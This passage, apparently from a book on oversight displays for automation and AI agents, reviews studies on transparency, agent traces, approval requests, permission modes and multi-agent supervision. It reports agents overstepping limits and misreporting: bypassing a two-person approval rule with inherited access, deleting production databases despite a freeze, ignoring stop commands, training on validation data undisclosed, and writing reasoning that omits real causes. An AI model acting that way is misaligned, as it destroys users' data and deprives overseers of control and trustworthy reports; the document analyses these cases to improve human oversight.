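### Letting operators choose how much they see

If extra content sometimes helps and sometimes gets in the way, operators could open it when they want it. Tatasciore and colleagues tested this in two experiments, one with 73 students and the other with 88. The display was fixed in some blocks of missions, and in another block students could ask for the fuller version.

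Students asked for the information on 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second, although it appeared without a wait and added no clutter. In the second experiment, 21 of the 88 students never asked for it and 12 always did. Students used the aid no more accurately with this choice than with a fixed display. In the first experiment, having the choice also raised reported workload, probably because deciding whether to look is a small task.

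Students tended to open the fuller display on missions that seemed harder. They rated the missions on which they opened it 5.5 out of 10 for difficulty, and the others 3.9. Telling them that a mission carried a higher penalty for mistakes made no significant difference to whether they opened it.

Opening the agent's reasons only when a mission looks hard is sensible if the risk lies in the operator's own uncertainty, but it doesn't help when a mission looks easy and the agent has made a mistake. Björklund's pilots showed the same weakness when they checked the mode labels no more reliably after changes they had made themselves. Putting the reasons behind a button saves space, but the line that would reveal a bad sensor probably has to be visible without a click.

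### Twenty-four Army aviators

Most of the experiments above gave participants one decision at a time. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) had 24 Army aviators, who had flown about 2,600 hours on average, do four tasks at once in a desktop simulation. The aviators put out warning lights, answered radio calls, held a drifting circle on a target and balanced fuel between tanks.

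The agent in this study estimates workload from the tasks in progress, takes over a task when the estimate passes an upper limit, and hands one back when it falls below a lower limit. In half the runs, a panel showed the estimate, the limits and some settings for changing how the agent decides. The study also varied who controlled the handovers. In half the runs the agent made them by itself, and in the other half it suggested them and the aviator could accept or ignore each suggestion. Every aviator did a ten-minute run with each of the four combinations.

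Vogl and colleagues conclude that the panel raised workload and that hiding it improved comprehension and projection. They recommend that Army aircraft hide such information by default. Their averages support only part of this. Higher scores in the table are better, except for rated workload. The last two rows come from freeze probes scored from 0 to 1.

| | Panel hidden, agent takes over | Panel hidden, aviator decides | Panel shown, agent takes over | Panel shown, aviator decides |
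|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Warning-light task | 63.8 | 66.6 | 67.6 | 67.3 |
| Rated workload (0–100) | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |
| Comprehension | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Projection | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |

The aviators multitasked more efficiently, did better on the warning lights and scored far higher on projection when the panel was shown. All three differences were statistically significant. Rated workload did not change. Comprehension was the only measure that was significantly better with the panel hidden.

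The mistake may have arisen in the statistics. Before testing workload, Vogl and colleagues reversed the sign of the performance scores so that a higher number always meant more workload, which makes their table easy to misread. They also reduced the ten workload measures to a few combined ones, using a method that gives each combined measure an arbitrary direction. Such a test can detect that the panel made a difference but not whether it helped. In their conclusion, they also credit transparency with supporting projection, which contradicts their own summary.

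The averages aren't clear evidence for the panel either. It included settings as well as information, so its benefits may come partly from control. Some of the projection questions weren't about the agent, such as one that asked how many seconds remained until the next request for a workload rating.

The way the agent handed over control had a clearer effect. Comprehension was much better when the aviators decided on the handover (partial eta-squared 0.63), and the panel then had almost no downside for them. One comprehension question was about which tasks the agent had taken over in the previous round, and someone who has just approved a handover has a good chance of remembering it. Asking for consent can therefore give operators some of the information a display would, though the requests would soon become a chore in a plant start-up with a hundred steps.

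### Workload and situation awareness across the studies

Van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed 17 experiments, selected from more than 1,500 articles. Displays with more content did not usually increase workload. Several experiments found a reduction, and only two found an increase. In one of those two, people's eyes rested longer on the fuller display. In the other, the increase came mainly from ratings of physical effort, which the experimenters attributed to extra reading.

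These findings apply best to people who have time to read. Tatasciore and colleagues note that in earlier experiments, more transparency did not offset the harm from competing tasks or severe time pressure.

There is less evidence on situation awareness, although the SAT model is meant to improve it. Only nine of the 17 experiments measured it, and some found an improvement while others found no effect. One experiment found an improvement with freeze probes but not in participants' ratings of their own awareness. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that such ratings may reflect confidence more than awareness.

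### Two ways of pooling the results

A review like this counts which experiments found an effect, while a meta-analysis combines the sizes of the effects. According to Pharmer and colleagues, a 2023 meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues found that transparency had a large effect on accuracy and a medium effect on speed. It also improved situation awareness and increased people's dependence on the automation.

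Given the vehicle experiments, we would expect accuracy and dependence to increase together. If the automation in the pooled studies was mostly right, greater dependence alone would produce some of the gain in accuracy.

Rajabiyazdi, in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, combined ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average. The question there was about all comparable studies, not only those ten, and the answer depends heavily on how much studies differ. Let τ be the standard deviation of the true effect from one study to another, v the typical sampling variance within a study, and k the number of studies. The standard error of the average effect is roughly

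√((τ² + v) / k)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the average effect is 0.35, τ is 0.6 and v is 0.06. With ten studies, the standard error is about 0.2 and the 95% interval runs from −0.05 to 0.75. This interval includes zero, so ten studies would not be enough to distinguish a useful average benefit from none.

The two analyses therefore don't necessarily contradict each other. A display's effect may really differ a great deal between tasks, in which case the average is a poor predictor of how well a new display will work.

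### An adviser waits for an answer

Of the 17 experiments in the review, 12 used participants with no expertise in the job, mostly students and local volunteers, and only four used experts. The Australian students learned their task in under an hour. As with the students in other automation studies, a display that helps them may do little for an experienced operator. It could also help an experienced operator more, since an expert could recognize a bad reason that a student would accept.

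The layered experiments also nearly always lack a baseline without the agent. They start with some information about the agent and then add more, so they can show that giving reasons works better than giving only a proposal, but not that the agent and its display together improve on a skilled person working alone. Gegoff and colleagues' experiment is unusual in including missions with neither a recommendation nor extra information.

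The largest gap is that participants had to supervise an agent and step in when needed, as a plant operator does, in only five of the 17 experiments. In another six, the agent proposed something and waited for a reply, and in the remaining six, participants only watched.

When an agent proposes an action, the operator has less to monitor, because the proposal arrives when a decision is needed and nothing happens until someone responds. The start-up agent doesn't wait for an answer before each step, so its operator has to notice that something needs checking as well as check it. Showing the agent's reasons on a screen helps the operator check a step but may not help them notice that it needs checking.

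The review includes the supervised agent from the third Halden experiment, which had dedicated displays. Van de Merwe and colleagues report that crews with the displays detected fewer deviations in the plant and checked system information less often, which makes that experiment's result more worrying. The displays were meant to have the opposite effect, and the finding fits the suspicion that a separate window draws attention away from the plant.

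A newer experiment is closer to real supervision. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues recruited 34 nautical navigators to interpret information from an autonomous system that keeps a ship from colliding or running aground. The participants know the job, and the experiment measures their awareness as well as their performance. But they were asked to interpret the display, so they were already paying attention to it, which can't be assumed of a navigator on a quiet night watch.

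### The case that the benefits are real

Researchers who consider the benefits established can cite *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, which reviews three research programs built on the SAT model and concludes that the model remains an effective tool. The programs studied the squad robot, an agent that acts as an intermediary between a person and several robots, and an agent that recommends plans. The review comes from the research effort it evaluates, though, and the same body of research includes Boyce's null result.

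In two experiments, Tatasciore and colleagues found that the fuller display did not make people use the aid more accurately. But when they pooled these results with their earlier work on the vehicle task, more transparency improved accuracy, sped up decisions, lowered workload and raised trust. A single experiment can easily miss a moderate effect, so the pooled result deserves more weight than either null result. The pooled benefits are unlikely to be due to chance, at least for this task, this aid and these participants.

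They could also defend the tendency to agree with the aid. When an aid is usually right, following it more often is a reasonable policy and increases the total number of good decisions. Whether the increase justifies the added errors depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. In the invented example above, the fuller display leads the operator to accept 3.2 more good recommendations in every 100 missions and 1.2 more bad ones. The fuller display is better overall as long as accepting a bad recommendation does less than about 2.7 times as much harm as refusing a good one.

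In the vehicle task, rejecting a good suggestion is as bad as accepting a bad one, since either way the participant sends the wrong vehicle. During a start-up, rejecting a good step causes a delay of a few minutes, while accepting a bad one might send steam into a valve that is still too cold.

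## Displays for AI agents that work on computers

In most of those experiments, people judged one recommendation at a time, but someone who gives an AI agent a whole task gets back a finished answer after minutes or hours of work that perhaps nobody watched. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), twelve employees of a large technology firm tried such tasks with an agent that operates a web browser. One task was to find how much a family of four would save over four visits to the Seattle Aquarium by buying annual passes. The agent searched websites for prices, did the arithmetic and gave a figure. The result was wrong in ten of the twelve attempts that ran to the end.

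An AI agent that works on a computer is a language model run in a loop. A surrounding program, the harness, sends the model the task, and the model replies with text that may include a command, such as a click or a line of code. The harness carries out the command, adds the result to the record of the exchange and sends that record back to the model, which writes the next step. The loop ends when the model writes a final answer. The full record is called the trace.

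### Text the agent writes about itself

The label PITCH on an MD-11 comes from the same automation that is flying the airplane in that mode, so pilots can nearly always trust it, even if they don't understand it. Researchers studying how 747 pilots react to false labels had to insert the false labels themselves.

A line in an AI agent's log may have no such connection to the machine. Another user in the same study ordered a pizza through the agent and added garlic puffs and fries. The user believed the log, which listed three items as added to the cart, but the cart in the browser held two.

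The harness keeps records that the model doesn't write, such as the exact command, the page returned and the files that changed. Most agent displays mix these records with the model's own descriptions. The table separates the two, with invented examples for the aquarium task.

| Part of the display | Example | Where the content comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | "1. Find ticket prices. 2. Find pass prices. 3. Compare four visits." | The model, before it has seen any website |
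| Live actions | A picture of the ticket page, captioned "Looking for child prices" | The harness supplies the picture, the model the caption |
| Approval request | "Buy the family pass with the saved card?" | The harness stops the run; the model may word the question |
| Trace | Sixty entries of commands, results and comments | Both, mixed together |
| Summary | "You would save $95 a year." | The model |
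| Evidence | The price page, with one figure highlighted | The harness supplies the page; the model may choose the figure |

Many models also write out their reasoning before they act. This text seems to answer Wiener's "Why did it do that?", but it can leave out the real reason. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), in 2025 researchers at the AI company Anthropic gave two models hints about the answers to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time.

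Newer models may write down less of their reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. A step with no written reasoning may now contain the hardest decision in the task, so users can no longer assume it was easy. A display that relies on written reasoning will have least to show at such a step, so it also needs to show the inputs the agent used and the results it got, which the harness can record.

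"What will it do next?" is also harder to answer. An analyst can list an autopilot's rules for changing modes and have a program search them for traps, as Rushby did, but a language model has no such list of rules. Its next step depends on everything in the record so far, including text from websites that nobody checked beforehand. The operator's only forecast is the agent's plan.

In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 experienced developers work on their own projects with their usual coding agents, then had them draw diagrams of how they supervised. Sheridan's older model of supervisory control has five stages: plan, teach, monitor, intervene and learn. From the diagrams, Park and colleagues identified seven, including two that Sheridan doesn't list separately, "wait" and "review". Unlike a pilot, who has to follow the autopilot in real time, a developer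 can leave and examine the work afterward, so the display has to be useful before, during and after the run.

### The plan

A plan is a short list of steps that the agent writes before it starts. Magentic-UI, the research system in the aquarium study, lets the user edit this plan. It shows the user how the agent has understood the task, while corrections are still easiest to make, and many participants added their own preferences at this stage.

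The plan can't include details the agent hasn't found yet. The aquarium's ticket prices vary by day, and Washington residents can claim a separate rate by ticking a box, but a sensible plan to "find ticket prices" would include neither detail. Participants also changed their minds after seeing partial results, and several wanted a clearer view of what had changed when the agent revised its plan.

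Users may also treat the plan as a record of what happened. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), a position paper, cites research in which experienced developers took an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for its actions. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues saw a related mistake in a second study, where twelve people judged finished answers using three kinds of summary: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a paragraph with clickable citations, and a list of the answer's requirements and the agent's assumptions.

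| Summary | Wrong answers that people recognized | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of steps | 9 of 23 | 390 seconds |
| Paragraph with citations | 12 of 23 | 390 seconds |
| Requirements and assumptions | 15 of 23 | 525 seconds |

People who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's process looked reasonable. The process usually was reasonable, but the agent had made a mistake in carrying out one step. However, each kind of summary had its own set of tasks, so easier tasks may explain some of the difference.

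### Live actions and short waits

While the agent works, the display can show the page it is on, the command it is running or a feed of recent steps. A user who is watching can catch a mistake early. In the aquarium study, only two of the twelve participants noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington. The agent had asked one of them about it, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment.

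Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, interviewed twelve daily users of agents about waiting 15 seconds to several minutes for an agent to finish. Ten often watched the agent to catch errors. One had stopped a run after seeing the agent look in the wrong folder, but most described the stream of text as illegible. Eleven said they switched to other work, which often absorbed them for longer than they intended. Nobody could predict how long a run would last, so they had to keep checking on it from wherever they were.

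The researchers then built Sidecar, a side chat next to the agent's window. A second model reads the run as it happens, suggests ideas to explore, and lists decisions the agent made that the user hadn't specified, such as a formula for how many dishes a party needs. Sidecar can't change the agent's work, so users can think aloud in it without triggering any action.

Sixteen people did one 15-minute task with Sidecar and one without, making either short videos or small web tools:

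| | Without Sidecar | With Sidecar |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting time spent in other browser tabs | 35% | 13% |
| Waits in which the person left the agent's tab | 26 of 56 | 7 of 63 |
| Median rating of fragmented attention (1–7) | 6 | 3 |
| Median rating of mental demand (1–7) | 2.5 | 5 |

Six participants found an unwanted decision while the agent was still running. That is the best evidence that the decision list helps with oversight, because Pu and colleagues measured attention and opinions but not whether people caught more errors or ended up with better work. The comparison condition had no side panel, so part of the benefit may come from having something relevant to do. Many participants also looked at Sidecar instead of the agent's code, a problem that researchers suspected with the separate agent displays at Halden. The decision list is one model's description of another model's work,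 although each card links to the text or code behind it.

### The approval request

An approval request pauses the agent before a consequential action until the user accepts or rejects it, so the user doesn't have to notice when to intervene. When a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, the agent bought a dozen for about $31 without asking for approval.

An approval request works only if the user reads it. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which users who approve prompt after prompt stop paying attention to what they are approving. The time that checking takes explains why. If an agent makes 40 requests in a run and each takes 20 seconds to check, the user needs about 13 minutes to check them all, which may be longer than the job would have taken by hand.

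*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of 695 reported incidents, describes other ways this safeguard fails. An agent may skip the checkpoint, or the system may have none before the one operation that matters. An agent can also inherit the authority of the person the checkpoint was supposed to involve. At Amazon's cloud business, a coding agent called Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access, which let it bypass a rule requiring two people to approve production changes. Kiro deleted and recreated an environment, and a service in mainland China went down for about 13 hours.

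Even a careful reader may have too few ways to respond. Participants in the aquarium study wanted to answer a request with an alternative, but they could only choose yes or no.

### The trace

A trace contains everything, so it is the best source for settling disputes about what the agent did, but also the hardest to read. Participants in the aquarium study called traces verbose and repetitive, and several looked only at the final answer unless something in it seemed odd.

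Better layout makes a trace easier to search. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) presents a display that shows the same run in several ways: a feed that separates reasoning from commands and their results, a timeline of how long each activity took, a console with only the code the agent ran, and a detailed log for debugging. Eight people answered questions about one agent run using AgentGUI and about a different run using the agent software's standard dashboard, with 14 or 15 questions per run. Half used AgentGUI first.

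Participants took an average of 90 seconds per question with AgentGUI and 145 seconds with the dashboard. They answered 93% of questions correctly with AgentGUI and 80% with the dashboard, though a single score of 50% pulled down the dashboard's average. They also rated the work as less demanding and less frustrating with AgentGUI.

Eight people are enough to show that an effect exists if it is large and consistent. Zhao and colleagues used a test based on all 2^8 = 256 ways the eight individual differences could have pointed. Its smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/256, or 0.008, which occurs only when all eight people do better with the same display. They reported that value for questions about how the agent had spent its time, so every participant answered those faster with AgentGUI. The size of the advantage is much less certain, and a different group of users might gain less.

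The quiz questions also limit what the study can show, even with more participants. Participants had to look up facts, such as what files the agent had produced, and the quiz pointed them to the information. A user reviewing real work doesn't know which question to ask. AgentGUI makes it quicker to confirm a suspicion, but the test didn't measure whether users become suspicious at the right time.

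### The summary and the choices it leaves out

Most users read the summary first, and some read nothing else. It gives the result and perhaps a sentence about how the agent got it. Even an accurate summary can omit a choice that the user would have overruled. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated one. Three of the six users didn't notice.

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, tested whether monitoring software could find such choices and bring them to the user. Their benchmark, AgentMonBench, has three sets of 100 programming cases. In the first, the researchers deleted requirements from a task description, and the monitor has to find program behavior that nobody asked for, such as a rule for scoring unanswered questions. In the second, they changed five behaviors in a working program in ways that its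 tests don't detect. The third uses real coding sessions in which a user later objected to something the agent had done. The monitor sees the record up to the objection and has to identify the decision that prompted it.

The monitors were eight AI models, including GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3. In the real sessions, they pointed to at least one correct piece of evidence in 34% to 55% of cases, depending on the model. When a program first grouped the record into linked activities, the range rose to 37% to 61%. The records averaged about 54,000 tokens (word fragments), roughly the length of a short novel. Across three of the models, the average hit rate on the original record fell from 67% for the shortest third of the sessions to 42% for the longest third, where users most need help.

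The set of real sessions probably makes the problem look easier than it is, because its answer key contains only decisions that a user noticed and objected to. A summary does the most damage when it hides a decision that nobody notices. Sun and colleagues also didn't test whether people make better judgments with the monitor's help. They tried it on five research tasks with OpenAI's Codex agent. In one, Codex had trained a model on validation data, the examples reserved for checking it, which gave a misleadingly high score. Codex told the user about this only when the monitor was used.

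### Evidence for each claim

A display can attach evidence to each statement, such as a screenshot with the relevant price highlighted, so the user can check the statement without searching the trace.

For their third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined this in a new display with the requirements and assumptions that had performed best in the second. Each requirement had a green check mark, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and clicking one led to the matching screenshot and trace entry. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished answers, half of them wrong, using the ordinary trace for four and the new display for the other four.

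People judged 77% of the answers correctly with the new display (37 of 48) and 73% with the ordinary trace (35 of 48). The published averages imply that they recognized 13 of the 24 wrong answers in both conditions, but rejected two correct answers with the ordinary trace and none with the new display. This matches the vehicle experiments, in which a fuller display made people agree more with good advice but did not help them catch more bad advice.

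The new display seemed to save time. People who recognized a wrong answer took 230 seconds with it and 271 with the ordinary trace, though the difference is within the margin of error. The new display also raised people's confidence when they accepted a wrong answer, from 3.6 out of 7 with the ordinary trace to 4.8.

The check marks may explain some of this. The researchers prepared them by hand from the agent's account, so if the trace wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the display showed a green check. In the second study, some participants had accepted wrong answers because evidence was present, without opening all of it. The new display also doesn't help with evidence the agent never looked for, and several participants wondered about better sources the agent had missed.

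By the formula for the Halden crews, twelve people give a good chance of detecting an improvement of about 0.8 standard deviations. The measured improvement in accuracy was 0.18 standard deviations, which would take roughly 240 people to confirm. The study can't rule out a small benefit, but it makes a large one unlikely, at least for people who had an open browser and could redo the task themselves, as many participants did.

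### Permission settings are modes

Users of AI agents have modes to track, as pilots do, though an agent has no fixed list of them. The permission settings determine what the agent may do without asking, so the same request can have very different results under different settings.

Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, reviewed 22 agent products and research systems and found several settings that affect how closely users supervise the agent. In the code editor Cursor, "auto-run" lets the agent approve its own actions. Some products let users write rules about when the agent must ask for approval. In OpenAI's Operator and ChatGPT agent, "watch mode" starts when the agent reaches a sensitive site, such as an email account or a bank's website. The user must then supervise the agent directly, and the agent stops taking its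 regular screenshots.

Each setting allows a mode error. A user who turned on auto-run for a throwaway project last week may start today's work expecting the agent to ask permission, but it won't. Someone who writes the rule "ask before spending money" may assume it covers a free trial that starts charging after a month, but the agent may interpret the rule differently.

Watch mode resembles automatic mode changes in a cockpit because the type of page triggers it, not the user. It protects private information, but a trace that depends on screenshots will have a gap in the most sensitive part of the run. Feng and colleagues add that requiring users to watch doesn't guarantee that they pay attention, as experience with driver assistance has shown.

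The most dangerous case is a mode that the user believes is on but the software doesn't enforce. In July 2025, a company founder told Replit's coding agent to change nothing during a freeze, and the agent deleted the company's production database. The founder had good reason to think the agent was read-only, but the freeze was only an instruction in a prompt. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent weighs such an instruction against its other instructions, whereas it can't cross a boundary that the surrounding software enforces. Sidecar's side chat is truly read-only because it has no means of changing the work.

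American rules for airliners don't accept the position of a selector switch as an indication of the current mode. An agent display built on the same principle would keep the agent's permissions in view during the run, instead of leaving them in a settings menu, and would distinguish limits that the software enforces from requests that the agent has only read. The founder needed to know whether "Cannot write to production" or "Asked not to write to production" applied.

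### Checking work that looks finished

Programmers who review an agent's code often rely on automatic tests, which give a clear pass or fail. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when wrong code passes the tests. Thirty-six people who knew at least basic Python each completed six small programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had an error that made the tests fail in two others, and had an error that the tests missed in the remaining two. The instructions explained that the tests covered only basic functions.

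Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden errors for which the researchers had a result. In 34 of the 43 cases where they didn't, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Most had done some checking. The researchers traced how far each attempt got:

| Stage | Tasks that reached it |
|---|---|
| All tasks with a hidden error | 71 |
| Some check beyond the automatic tests | 65 |
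| A check aimed at a specific requirement | 40 |
| A result that exposed the error | 35 |
| The participant recognized the error | 30 |
| The participant fixed it | 26, plus 2 by other routes |

The largest loss is at the third row. In one task, the program had to add up a member's charges, and the faulty code ignored refunds. Testing a $50 charge followed by a $50 refund would reveal the error, because the balance should be zero, but rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check the code" might not. Participants had to think of that test, and nothing on the screen showed that the passing tests didn't include a refund. In five cases, participants produced a result that exposed the error but didn't see what it meant, much like the pilots who looked at VNAV ALT and took no action.

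An obvious failure made people more careful for a short time. When a task with a hidden error came directly after one whose tests had failed, participants fixed 12 of 24 errors. When one correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. The second figure comes from only six people, so the drop may be much smaller than it looks. If the drop is real, people using a highly reliable agent will quickly become less careful, because it does many tasks correctly between errors.

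After the first three tasks, participants saw which of their solutions had failed. They then fixed 51% of the hidden errors, up from 28%, mainly because they targeted their checks better and understood the results better. Practice may also have helped. Self-described beginners fixed 17% of the errors, compared with 57% for advanced programmers.

The study had three times as many participants as each of the aquarium researchers' studies, but it used only a handful of planted errors. Participants fixed 8% of the errors in the hardest task and 75% in the easiest, so the overall rate of 39% could easily have been 20% or 60% with a different set of errors. The gap between confidence and success probably generalizes better, since it appeared in both rounds.

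### What goes wrong outside the laboratory

Wang and colleagues collected their 695 incidents from two public databases of AI failures, as they stood in June 2026. They sorted the incidents into twelve kinds of failure, and an incident could count as more than one kind. They also divided the incidents by autonomy. The user was involved in each thing the system did, as with a chatbot, in 453 incidents, and the agent took the lead in the other 242.

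The table shows the five kinds of incident most relevant to displays and controls. The percentages are shares of all incidents at that level of autonomy.

| Kind of failure | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Users couldn't see what the agent was doing or about to do | 19 (4%) | 19 (8%) |
| Users couldn't easily pause, redirect or limit it | 45 (10%) | 36 (15%) |
| Nobody noticed the error before it had effects | 114 (25%) | 38 (16%) |
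| The failure was visible, but too late to stop | 6 (1%) | 54 (22%) |
| An attempt to stop it or hand over to a person failed | 25 (6%) | 17 (7%) |

These figures can't show how often agents fail, because the databases contain only what somebody reported, and Wang and colleagues draw no conclusions from the differences in the counts. Their search also missed some relevant cases. They checked 280 of the 2,775 records they had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the collection, which suggests they missed about 230 in all. News reports are more likely to mention a deleted database than what was on the screen beforehand, so poor visibility is probably more common than the 38 cases imply.

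The jump from 1% to 22% is still worth taking seriously because it is large and its cause is easy to understand. A chatbot's mistake is usually a sentence that does no harm until a person acts on it, while an agent's mistake is often an action that can do harm directly.

Sometimes the user sees the problem but the controls don't work. A director of alignment research at Meta watched an agent called OpenClaw start deleting the messages in her Gmail inbox. She sent stop commands from her phone, but it continued. By the time she reached her computer and ended the process, it had permanently deleted more than 200 emails. Article 14 of the EU AI Act describes a "stop" button, and a message typed into a chat is a poor substitute for one.

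In another case, an agent acted too quickly for a display to help. A coding agent in Cursor, working on a routine task, deleted the production database of the company PocketOS, along with its backups, in about nine seconds. By the random-look formula for mode labels, a user who glances at the screen once a minute on average has a 14% chance of looking within those nine seconds, and would then have to understand the command and stop it. An approval request would have given the user time, but perhaps not the necessary information. The agent was using an access token issued by the company's hosting service for managing domain names, and nothing about the token indicated that it could also delete production data.

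## Following several agents at once

The nine-second PocketOS deletion would have been hard to catch even for a user watching one agent. A user who glances at a screen once a minute has a 14% chance of looking during those nine seconds. If the user divides the glances evenly among five agents, each agent gets a look every five minutes on average, and the chance falls to about 3%.

Most problems last longer than nine seconds, so the operator gets to them eventually, but by then may have forgotten what the agent was doing. "Step 41: waiting for drain valve" is enough for an operator who has followed the first 40 steps, but one returning from four other agents also needs to know which plant this is, what has already gone wrong, and what they last told the agent. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers who regularly ran several coding agents in parallel,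 most often three. One said that after concentrating on one window, they could not remember, or even find, the instructions given in another.

### How many agents one person can follow

Researchers who study robots have a formula for this. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, define "fan-out" as an estimate of how many robots one person can operate effectively at once. It depends on neglect time, which is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance becomes unacceptable, and on interaction time, which is how long the person needs to get it working well again:

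fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Fan-out, the number of agents one person can manage at once, is the time an agent can run alone divided by the time it needs attention, plus 1. The division gives the number of other agents the person can attend to while the first runs alone, and the 1 counts the first agent. For example, if each agent can run alone for 12 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of attention, the fan-out is 12/3 + 1 = 5. If the person also needs 2 minutes to recall what the agent was doing, each interaction takes 5 minutes, and the fan-out is 12/5 + 1 = 3.4, or three whole agents.

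Olsen and Goodrich divide an interaction into choosing a robot, understanding its situation, planning what it should do, and turning the plan into commands. They suspected that understanding the situation is the main limit on fan-out, however capable the robots are. More autonomy helps less if it also gives the person more to catch up on. In the example, doubling the neglect time to 24 minutes raises fan-out from 3.4 to 5.8 if catching up still takes 2 minutes, but only to 4.4 if it takes 4.

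The formula also assumes that the person attends to each agent as soon as it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, dropped that assumption by adding waiting time:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

A vehicle may wait because the operator is busy with another one, or because the operator has lost situation awareness and hasn't noticed that the vehicle needs help. In this version, interaction time includes the time the operator needs to recall a vehicle's situation.

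Agents can wait a long time even when the person notices everything. The five agents in the example would keep the person busy every minute, and they would have to ask for help in perfect rotation to avoid waiting. If the running and attention times instead vary randomly (following exponential distributions) around the same averages, standard queueing formulas give an average wait of 3.7 minutes before the person starts on a request. Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which operators did significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. Under perfect rotation, three of these agents would keep the person busy 60% of the time and four would keep them busy 80% of the time, so three is a more realistic limit even without counting recall time.

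Cummings and Mitchell tested four displays with 12 people, most of them officers or officer trainees, who each supervised four simulated drones on bombing missions. The displays were a text table, a color-coded timeline, a timeline that highlighted busy periods and recommended changes, and a timeline with automation that armed and fired weapons unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. Three people used each display.

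Most of the waiting came from problems that operators hadn't noticed. These waits averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for waits in queues. Adding the waits lowered the predicted fan-out by 36% with the most automated display and by up to 67% with the others. Operators whose timeline recommended changes struggled most, because they became absorbed in smoothing out future busy periods and lost track of what the drones needed now.

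These differences are uncertain because there were only three people per display. Cummings and Mitchell also inferred lost awareness whenever a drone had a problem and the operator wasn't doing anything, so they may have counted some silent thinking as inattention.

*Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) separates how long a robot can manage alone from how long the person thinks it can, and reports that the two most common models overestimated fan-out in an experiment. In our example, a cautious user who checks every 4 minutes on agents that could run for 12 has a fan-out of 4/3 + 1 = 2.3. An overconfident user checks too rarely, so agents that stop early wait unnoticed. A display can help both users by showing how long each agent is likely to run before it needs attention.

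### Two agents at a time

Fan-out is about whether the person can keep up, but adding agents may also make the work harder and reduce awareness. In *The Impacts of Multi-Agent Quantity, Type and Transparency on Mental Workload*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2023) had 12 undergraduates work with agents one at a time or two at once, keeping the total number of tasks the same. One kind of agent recommended unmanned vehicles for missions and the other kept a ship on its course.

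| Students' ratings | One agent at a time | Two agents at once |
|---|---|---|
| Mental workload | 39.8 | 48.3 |
| Situation awareness | 25.0 | 16.6 |
| Being out of the loop | 12.7 | 15.9 |

All three differences were statistically significant. When students watched two agents at once, their awareness was lower when the agents were of different kinds (15.1) than when they were of the same kind (18.2). This makes sense if an operator needs a separate mental model for each kind of agent. However, the students rated their own awareness, and Xu and colleagues did not report task accuracy for this experiment.

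In a second experiment, 22 undergraduates used displays that either showed the agents' reasons or left them out. Accuracy rose from about 75% to 82% when the reasons were visible, and workload fell. Every display covered the same number of agents, so we can't tell whether reasons become more useful as the number grows.

### Putting every agent in one picture

A supervisor who opens each agent's display in turn has to find the same facts in every window. *Extending MAPE-K to support Human-Machine Teaming* (Cleland-Huang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2022) describes a display for emergency drones that merges the possible states of all active drones into one diagram. A colored token marks each drone's current state. In the paper's example, the green drone is on standby, red and orange are searching, purple is doing surveillance, and blue has found a victim.

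An operator who knows the diagram can see what each drone is doing and which states it could enter next. Clicking on a drone shows more detail. The design only works if the drones have a known set of states. The start-up agent has one, since it follows a written procedure, but an AI software agent can take steps that nobody listed in advance. A diagram of such agents could show only broad states, such as planning, working, waiting and finished. Cleland-Huang and colleagues describe the design but report no experiment with operators.

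### Showing the agents that need attention

Another approach is status by exception, which makes the agents in trouble prominent and keeps the rest in the background. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026) includes an example dashboard for twelve agents, with a table sorted by how much attention each one needs. Agents that the system can't reach come first, with their last known tasks marked "stale", and every row shows the time since the agent's last signal. These details would help an operator recognize that the start-up agent has crashed, even though its frozen "Step 41" looks like a planned hold.

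Sorting agents by need saves operators the time of choosing which one to attend to, but it relies on a good measure of which agent needs attention most. Olsen and Goodrich describe a security system that shows the guard whichever camera detects the most movement. In a windstorm, the guard would see mostly waving trees. The drone display lets people adjust the alert rules. It always shows essential alerts and adds others in order of priority until the screen reaches a set limit.

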